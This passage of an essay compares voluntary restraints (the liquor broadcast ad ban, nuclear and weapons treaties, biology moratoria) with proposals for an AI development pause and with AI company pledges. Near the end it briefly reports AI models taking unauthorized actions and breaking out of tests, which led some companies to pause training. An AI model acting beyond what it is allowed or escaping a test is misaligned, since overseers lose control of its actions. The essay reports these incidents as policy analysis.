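There are two accounts of how the ban on radio liquor advertisements started. A spokeswoman for the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), told The Christian Science Monitor in 1996 that the distillers had offered to stay off radio as a peace gesture. Prohibition had ended in 1933, and they were grateful to have their licenses back. History Matters, a website at George Mason University, attributes the ban to the broadcasters. The FCC had no authority to ban liquor advertisements, but it threatened to hold hearings before renewing the licenses of stations that ran them, so the broadcasters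 stopped accepting the advertisements.

Both accounts may be true, and together they help explain why the ban lasted. A distiller that wanted to break it would have needed a station willing to risk trouble with the FCC. Congress also considered banning all liquor advertisements in the 1950s, so a distiller that advertised on television might have led to a stricter law for the whole industry.

DISCUS itself relied on persuasion. According to its *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018), a review board considers complaints about advertisements and urges companies to change or withdraw any that break the DISCUS code. DISCUS claims that its members have complied with every decision. It has an interest in claiming this, but anyone with a television could check whether distillers were keeping the broadcast ban.

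Commercials are public, so the detection lag was close to zero. In the two-company example, the threat of renewed advertising can sustain restraint if the discount factor is at least (60 − 50)/(60 − 40), or 0.5. Almost any firm is that patient if its rivals can air their own commercials within a few months.

For a long time, the ban did not seem to hurt the distillers much either. In 1979, Doron cited their steady growth as evidence that an industry could do well without television advertising. But that was the best year American distillers had had, and their sales then fell from about 200 million cases to 135 million in 1996.

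### Why Seagram broke the ban

Brewers and winemakers had never joined the distillers' voluntary restraint on advertising. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44% to 29% of the American alcohol market, while beer rose from 45% to 59%. In 1995, brewers spent $626 million on television advertising.

Suppose the two firms in the example are distillers, and that beer commercials take away profit that the distillers could keep by advertising too. If neither distiller advertises and brewers take 24 of the 100, each distiller gets 38. If both advertise and keep the whole 100, each gets 40 after paying for its campaign. Both distillers now do better when both advertise than when neither does, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither should want their agreement not to advertise.

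It is less clear that staying off television caused the decline. Analysts quoted in Regulation also blamed healthier lifestyles, stricter attitudes to drunk driving and a shift away from strong drinks. Most of the lost sales were of whiskey, while vodka, rum and tequila gained market share even though they were not on television either. But many in the industry blamed the ban. Bourbon Plus' *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* quotes a liquor industry figure who says it "turned out to be not the world's greatest decision". As with Grace's racers, the agreement depended more on what the firms believed about their payoffs than on whether they were right.

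In the fall of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to resume broadcast advertising. They decided to start on cable and local stations without announcing that they were leaving the voluntary ban. Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whiskey on a cable channel during an equestrian event in March 1996 and ran the commercial on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June, the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. Seagram complained that the ban penalized distillers because brewers and winemakers faced no restrictions.

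The other distillers did not punish Seagram. The owner of Baileys Irish Cream began asking stations about airtime, and another distiller soon followed. On November 7, 1996, within eight months of Seagram's first commercial, a DISCUS board representing about 90% of American spirits sales voted unanimously to end the ban, which had covered television for 48 years.

The unanimous vote to end the ban could mean that every distiller had come to prefer advertising. But it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, because distillers that still preferred the ban had little reason to defend it once Seagram was on the air. The press had reported in October that most DISCUS members favored ending the ban, but Seagram had already been advertising for months by then.

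The threat of a law had also weakened. In May 1996, the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, which suggested that a complete ban on liquor commercials might not survive in court. The ruling may have influenced the vote in November, but it cannot explain why Seagram started running commercials, since the memorandum and the first commercial came before it.

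### The broadcasters' refusal

After the agreement ended, ABC, CBS and Fox still refused liquor commercials, as did large cable channels such as ESPN and MTV. NBC left the decision to its stations but advised them to refuse. President Clinton urged the distillers to "get back on the ban", and the FCC's chairman called on broadcasters to reject the advertisements.

Broadcasters had a financial reason to agree. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that many privately feared liquor commercials would lead to restrictions on their lucrative beer advertising. Seagram had anticipated this problem in its memorandum.

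The refusals slowed the return of liquor advertising but did not stop it. In July 1997, the FCC split two to two on whether to investigate, so no inquiry began. By April 1998, Seagram's commercials had appeared in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). DISCUS later counted about 200 local television stations, 2,000 radio stations and 200 cable systems that had accepted liquor advertisements since 1996, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Does TV need a nip?*. Two members of Congress still accused a national network of profiteering when it decided to accept them, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

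### From commercials to research

A cigarette company in 1996 might have had as strong a commercial reason as Seagram to advertise on television, but it could not have done so, because the ban on televised cigarette advertising was a law. The distillers' ban was voluntary, so it lasted only as long as the largest distillers were willing to keep it, and they could not make the brewers join. In a voluntary pause among AI companies, Chinese developers or any American company that refused to sign could be in the brewers' position.

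However, the law did not stop cigarette companies from spending the money elsewhere, and distillers also advertised heavily in other media while they stayed off the air. AI companies would have similar alternatives if a pause covered only large training runs. They could look for more efficient algorithms, or use more computing power to run the models they already had. These substitutes may be more dangerous than magazine advertisements, because they can produce the capabilities that the pause was meant to delay.

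AI research also enlarges its market more than brand advertising does. A better model takes customers from rivals, but people also pay for it to do work that no earlier model could do. AI companies would therefore give up far more revenue by pausing together than cigarette companies gave up by leaving television. If they looked only at revenue, they might all prefer racing to a shared pause, like the advertisers whose campaigns raised the market to 130. Their main reason to want a shared pause is the danger of continuing.

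Cheating is also harder to detect in research than in television advertising. Seagram could not advertise on television without the public seeing it, but a pause in research would need inspectors to detect violations.

Companies that supply computing power could play a role similar to the broadcasters' by refusing to serve a firm that broke the pause. Networks refused liquor commercials partly to protect their much larger business in beer advertising. But some of the biggest cloud providers, including Google, are developing frontier models themselves, so they might have as much reason to break the pause as the firms they were supposed to refuse.

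## Arms control and research moratoria

Most weapons research, unlike liquor advertising, happens out of public view, so governments that agree to limit weapons have to decide how to check on each other. Biologists who have paused risky experiments faced the same question on a smaller scale. The agreements below differ in what outsiders could see and in what happened when someone cheated.

| | What it limited | What outsiders could see | How long restraint held |
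|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and other large warships | Ships under construction, but not their exact size | About 15 years |
| Nuclear test moratorium (1958) | All nuclear tests | Most tests, but not the preparations | Almost 3 years |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Tests in the air, underwater and in space | Nearly all forbidden tests | More than 60 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Very little | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
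| Recombinant DNA moratorium (1974) | Certain genetic experiments | Published results | About 7 months, until safety rules replaced it |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Declared sites and flight tests | About 20 years before an alleged breach, 31 in all |

### A test pause without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world came to fear the fallout. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the other two countries also stopped. The year would start on October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. All three held last-minute tests in September and October, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

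The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the pause began. On November 7, Eisenhower (1958) said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing "for the time being". If he had followed a grim trigger strategy, the pause would have ended in its first week. Instead, the Soviet tests stopped and the pause took hold.

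The commitments became weaker over time. The United States extended its own to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) promised only to announce any new tests in advance. Time reported that the Soviet Union had said it would not test again until another country did. For the next 20 months, the pause depended on these two statements, and neither country tested. In the simplest models, neither side pauses at all if both know the last day, but this pause continued past two expiry dates.

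The nuclear testing moratorium ended during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing, and started on September 1. President Kennedy said in an address that the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but its atmospheric tests were not due to begin until late April 1962. The Soviet Union therefore gained a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, even though its breach was public immediately.

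Kennedy did not think the Soviet tests had given the Soviet Union superiority, but he feared that another series might if the West made no progress. He had considered pausing again while keeping American laboratories ready to test, but concluded that this was impossible because top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. AI companies might find it easier to stay ready, since their engineers and chips could serve customers during a pause.

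Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". However, the inspectors the United States had been asking for would have checked whether suspicious tremors were nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union did not hide its tests in 1961. Inspectors could have helped only by watching for preparations at the test sites. Even then, the only penalty available was American testing, which Khrushchev evidently accepted. His own military was pressing him to resume, as the Pentagon was pressing Kennedy. France, which had never joined the pause, had been testing since February 1960, and this gave the Soviet Union an excuse.

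### Why governments refuse inspectors

The talks on a permanent nuclear test ban went on for years without agreement, mostly because of disputes over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to a sample of suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

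These numbers imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have a 90% chance of reaching at least one test. Six visits would have a 48% chance, and three would have a 27% chance. By this measure, Kennedy's last position was closer to the Soviet one than to the original American demand.

Khrushchev objected to the number of visits, but his deeper objection was to what inspectors would find. He wrote in his memoirs that if he had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

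*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is fear of what monitoring would reveal. In its model, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own weapons, than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

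Suppose peace is worth 100 to two states together, and a payoff in the next period is worth 99% of the same payoff now. Fighting destroys 10 of the 100 and leaves the inspecting state with 55 and the inspected state with 35. If the inspected state builds a new weapon, it can get 75. Each attempt to build one reduces its payoff by 1, and without inspections its rival could not detect the attempt. Inspections also shift some of the payoff from fighting from the inspected state to the inspecting state, in proportion to the chance that they would catch a cheat. Coe and Vaynman's formulas then give these limits.

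| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Payoff shifted by complete monitoring | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most that the inspected state can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 10% | 30 | 33% | 23% |
| 20% | 10 | 83% | 30% |

In the first row, any chance of detection between 25% and 70% makes an agreement possible. In the second, inspections would expose too many secrets. In the third, the inspected state could arm so quickly that only very intrusive monitoring would deter it, and that would also expose too much. Fast progress in AI would make a pause harder to verify for the same reason. An inspector who examines an AI company's training runs might also learn the secret methods that give the company its lead.

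Inspections can also fail when the inspected state has complied. Iraq had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Without adequate verification, this severe penalty fell on a country that no longer had the forbidden weapons.

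### Limiting only what outsiders can see

Countries can avoid disputes over inspections by limiting only activities that rivals can monitor from a distance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in August 1963, when they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. They left out underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspections. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, but the Soviet Union had refused, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

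The treaty had no inspectors and set no penalties. The United States relied on a worldwide network of instruments that could detect the sound, tremors and radioactive debris from an explosion. The treaty also forbids underground tests that leak debris across a border, and in January 1965 the United States collected debris from a Soviet test that had done so. The Soviet Union denied that anything had escaped. An American test in 1970 sent radioactive particles into Canada. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicize such leaks and raised them with each other privately. Like the refiners in the Sugar Institute, they handled small breaches without abandoning the treaty.

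This restraint has lasted far longer than the moratorium did, but the three countries gave up much less. They could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and they did so routinely, much as cigarette companies moved their advertising from television to magazines. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. They mattered less to the superpowers than the brewers did to the distillers, because they were too far behind for their tests to make the superpowers abandon the treaty.

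The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also limited weapons that rivals could observe. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building most new battleships for ten years. The treaty capped the size of each ship and the total tonnage of each fleet, and allowed Japan 60% as much tonnage as Britain or the United States. It provided for no inspections, but battleships were enormous and took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers would reveal any large violation in time for rivals to respond. Coe and Vaynman report that the powers did not expect to catch small excesses in tonnage but thought these hardly mattered.

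The same governments never managed to limit their armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so verification would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise of protection.

Like a battleship, a large AI data center is visible to rivals, who can see it from space. But as with an aircraft factory, they can't tell from its appearance how it is being used, and its chips could be training a new model or serving customers. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an essay published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that governments cannot inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor, because data, algorithms, computing power and talent are spread across the world economy. The argument is more convincing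 for algorithms and talent than for computing power, which is concentrated in large buildings full of specialized chips.

The limits in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty slowed the building of battleships, but the navies competed in large cruisers instead, because the treaty did not restrict their number. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Japan left openly, so better verification would not have kept it in. The treaty set no penalty for leaving, and the threat that the United States would outbuild Japan was fairly weak, since Congress had for years funded fewer ships than the treaty allowed.

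After the limits expired, Japan built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size. Counting battleships did not necessarily reveal how powerful they were.

Better technology can let rivals see more of each other's activities. Coe and Vaynman point out that talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks, known as SALT I, succeeded a few years later, after satellites could count missile silos from space.

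### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

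Western governments learned the scale of the program only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. This slow detection explains why the Soviet Union could cheat for so long, but even after the defection, American and British leaders pressed it in private and imposed no penalty. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

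Biological weapons are especially hard to inspect for. A weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and it needs to produce far less material than a missile factory. From 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain arranged visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped after a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military sites. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The American government therefore seemed to believe that neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements could be met.

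### Missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles traveled on trucks that could avoid satellite detection by moving at night, so verifying compliance required inspectors.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most secret factories. The United States later proposed access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman think this narrower approach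 made the treaty possible.

By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all, according to NATO. Inspectors first counted each side's missiles and then watched their destruction. They could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Both countries disarmed without either having to punish the other, in large part because verification let each watch the other destroy its missiles.

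The inspections ended in May 2001. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia secretly began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and started testing it later that decade. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia tested the 9M729 beyond that range from a fixed launcher and below it from a mobile one, and that these tests together allegedly gave it a forbidden mobile missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and accused the United States of placing missile defense launchers in Europe that could also fire cruise missiles.

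The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States did not announce economic measures against companies involved in the missile's development, or research on a missile of its own, until December 2017. It left the treaty in August 2019, about a decade after the alleged tests began.

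The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act when opponents break agreements because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Its long delay in responding to Russia's 9M729 missile fits this description. But the main penalty available was to leave the INF Treaty, which also freed Russia to deploy the missiles openly. An AI company that responded to a rival's cheating by ending its own pause would likewise free the rival to race openly.

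It is also unclear how far the withdrawal was a punishment. President Trump cited Russia's alleged breach, but also China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, blamed the recklessness of both the Russian and American governments.

After the treaty ended, President Putin offered a voluntary moratorium under which Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, as Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The promise had little value to them because they believed Russia was already breaking it. Putin suggested mutual inspections in 2020, but the two sides never agreed on any, and Russia ended its moratorium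 in August 2025.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the conflict between transparency and security by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a country had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason to doubt that inspectors would keep those secrets.

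### A pause among biologists

Recombinant DNA technology lets scientists combine genes from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off some experiments with it. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of tumor viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules for most of the work. Nobody is known to have broken the pause in those seven months.

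There were no inspectors, so the lack of known breaches might be weak evidence of compliance. For years, nobody could prove that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention either. But an academic biologist gains from an experiment mainly by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. An army or an AI company, by contrast, can benefit from a weapon or model it keeps secret.

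The pause was short, and the biologists knew a conference would soon reconsider it, so they gave up little by waiting. A later case suggests that a scientists' pause can last somewhat longer. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals for 60 days, but they ended up waiting a year. Neither case is strong evidence about pauses that last many years.

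Both groups were also small. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the forbidden experiments, and they depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had developed a widely used plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries new genes into bacteria. He asked scientists who wanted it to promise not to use it for certain dangerous experiments. A researcher who broke the pause would have risked losing colleagues' help as well as their respect.

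Commercial pressure during the pause was low but not absent. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, but Genentech, the company that led its commercial use, was not founded until 1976. By 1977, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. By then the rules were compulsory for them, unlike the earlier pause. This is only one incident, but it suggests that researchers may break even a compulsory rule when the potential reward is large enough.

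The NIH, which funded much of the research, issued its rules in June 1976, more than a year after the pause had ended, so they cannot explain why scientists observed it. The expectation of rules may have helped, since few researchers would want to offend the agency that funded them. In 1981, the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a researcher who had tried gene therapy on patients without the required approval.

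Scientists' disapproval alone has not always been enough to stop risky research. In 2015, the organizers of an international meeting on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create genetically edited babies until the risks were better understood. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway and revealed the births in 2018. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others.

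There are also only a few leading AI companies, and their researchers know one another. But the companies answer to investors instead of a public funding agency, can profit from work they never publish, and stand to gain far more than biologists did in 1974.

### The trouble with a few famous cases

How long these agreements lasted is a poor guide to whether inspections work. The INF Treaty had inspectors and lasted 31 years, while the partial test ban had none and has lasted twice as long. Governments insist on inspectors when cheating would be both tempting and hard to detect, so treaties with inspections tend to be the difficult ones. They mostly sign treaties without inspections when violations would be obvious or they would give up little by complying. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, and it is still in force more than fifty years later, so a treaty can also remain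 in force long after the restraint it requires has ended.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that varied in period, weapons and countries, and whose arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes their theory more credible than one built on a single treaty. But several things often changed at once. Between the failed INF talks of the early 1980s and the successful ones, American negotiators designed less intrusive inspections, and Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in the Soviet Union. He wanted to reduce the arms race and was less worried about what inspectors might see, so it is hard to say how much the less intrusive inspections mattered on their own.

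Governments that do not want an agreement can also use inspections as an excuse to avoid one. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that one has to understand why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to make an agreement enforceable.

The effect of enforcement is even harder to measure because, as with cartels, threats that worked left no breach to study. When the Soviet Union tested for a few days after the 1958 deadline, and when underground tests leaked after 1963, the other side responded mildly and restraint continued. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and when the United States accused Russia of deploying forbidden missiles, the responses were eventually much stronger and the agreements ended. Governments probably chose mild responses because the breaches were small, so these cases don't show that mild responses work better.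 A mild response would probably not have persuaded Khrushchev to stop after the first of his 40 tests.

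## What AI companies have pledged and done

Since 2023, AI companies have made many promises about safety but very few about how fast they develop AI. The steps below include calls, which only ask others to act; conditional offers, which take effect if rivals do the same; unilateral acts, which take effect whatever rivals do; and agreements, in which several companies accept the same terms.

| | Kind of step | What it limited | Who could check | Stated penalty |
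|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Call | Nothing | – | – |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Agreement | Nothing about speed | Anyone, from public documents | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Agreement | Models above each company's own risk thresholds | Mostly the company itself | None |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Conditional offer | Frontier development, if rivals stopped too | Nobody yet | – |
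| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Call | Nothing | – | – |
| Pauses after security incidents, 2026 | Unilateral acts | Some training runs and releases | The company itself | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Agreement | Nothing about speed | Auditors the company hires | None |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | Unilateral acts | One training run, and the use of new models in research | Outside evaluators, in part | None |

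### The six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, but it proposed no way to verify it. No laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

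Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked without agreeing to anything. Outsiders who knew only that GPT-4 had no successor yet could not have told whether OpenAI was deliberately holding back or was just between training runs.

### Scoring the promises

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 on matters such as testing, security and research on social risks, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen companies on 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. A company scores 1 on an indicator if public documents show that it did what the excerpt describes.

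OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the next five companies all scored at least 66%. The average across all sixteen companies was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this.

These scores measure what companies can show in public, which may differ from what they do. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero. But a company could satisfy the indicator "advances AI safety research" while doing very little of it. Like the chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" in waste, this commitment is easy to keep because it is vague.

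At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made commitments that came closer to a pause. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

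The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not, including all three Chinese signatories. Publishing a framework was probably the easiest part of the commitment to keep and certainly the easiest to check, so the missing frameworks are a bad sign for the harder parts. Some of the eight may have thought the promise mattered less for them because they were not building the most capable models.

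In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. All scored low. In another version of the study, scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and companies generally did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They are more critical of the commitments' vagueness, which often makes it impossible to determine whether a company has kept them.

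*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes several ways an outside reviewer could assess a company's safety commitments. The reviewer could grade the commitments as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the company could first turn them into specific controls for the reviewer to test, as companies do in financial audits. The second method gives clearer answers, but the company or a firm it pays would identify or design the controls.

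Some of these promises now have legal force. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the $7.5 billion gain from cheating in the earlier example. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a framework that commits them to little is easier to follow.

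### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also protect themselves by making a promise conditional. In its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

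Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became conditional in stages. The first version, from 2023, required the company to pause training if its safety measures were not ready for the next model. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Under the 2026 revision, if Anthropic is ahead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer has a lead.

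The case for such clauses is that a sacrifice may achieve nothing once a rival has gone ahead. If one neighbor has already lit candles in Conitzer's flammable house, the other gains little by sitting in the dark. Some supporters of these policies add that the policies are useful even if not ironclad, because regulators can later turn practices that companies have tried into minimum standards.

The case against these conditions is that they release a company from its promise when the promise matters most. The danger is likely to be greatest when several companies are close together and one of them is cutting corners on safety. That is also when OpenAI's clause would apply and Anthropic would have little lead to give up. Under Anthropic's rule, a company two months ahead would have to delay for about two months if its rivals kept their pace. If two companies were level, neither would have to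 delay, even if both thought the next model was dangerous.

Matching clauses also make every promise depend on the least reliable company. Suppose five companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards, and a lapse by any one releases the rest from their promises. The chance that all five stay bound is 59%. A sixth company that never promised anything could also release them all.

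These clauses resemble grim trigger but deter less. A cartel member that cuts its price in response to cheating hurts the cheater by taking its customers. An AI company that lowers its safeguards may barely hurt the rival that lowered its own first, while adding to a danger that everyone shares. The clauses therefore protect the companies that wrote them more than they discourage cheating. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change helps somewhat, since rivals would not have to guess what it was doing. It would help more if someone other than OpenAI decided whether a rival's actions had triggered the clause.

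### An offer and a release

In June 2026, Anthropic made an offer with this kind of condition. It accompanied the company's report on AI systems that build their own successors, which the Council on Foreign Relations dates to June 4. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. They wanted laboratories to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped, so that nobody could secretly use a slowdown to get ahead.

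OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and it topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. The release didn't break the offer, because Anthropic had not promised to stop alone and no rival had stopped. But it does show that the offer constrained Anthropic little. Nobody had built a system for verifying a pause, so the condition could not yet be met. A company that sincerely wanted a shared pause would have behaved the same way that week as one that only wanted to appear to.

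That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a more specific request to governments. It called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to global annual revenue and increased for repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. They would enforce safety at the point of deployment but would not limit how fast companies could train models.

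An order that President Trump signed around the same time gave security agencies up to 30 days of early access to the most cyber-capable models, but only if companies volunteered. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

The employees' letter followed on July 28. Of its first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google, and 267 were anonymous. Judging by these numbers, a company that broke a pause might face trouble from its own staff, at least at Anthropic. But most of them gave up little by signing, and the letter did not commit them or their employers to anything.

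### Pausing after an accident

Companies have been more willing to stop work when their own models took unauthorized actions. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training or releases for this reason by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests where it had deliberately turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards.

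Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

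These are the clearest cases of AI companies stopping work they could have continued, though neither company stopped developing frontier models. They fit the record of Responsible Care, whose members did better on accidents than on pollution. An AI model that breaks out of a test can embarrass its maker, expose the maker's secrets and lead to lawsuits. The companies had a selfish reason to pause whatever their rivals did, so their pauses are weak evidence of whether they would stop for the sake of the industry or the public.

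### Four leaders in nine hours

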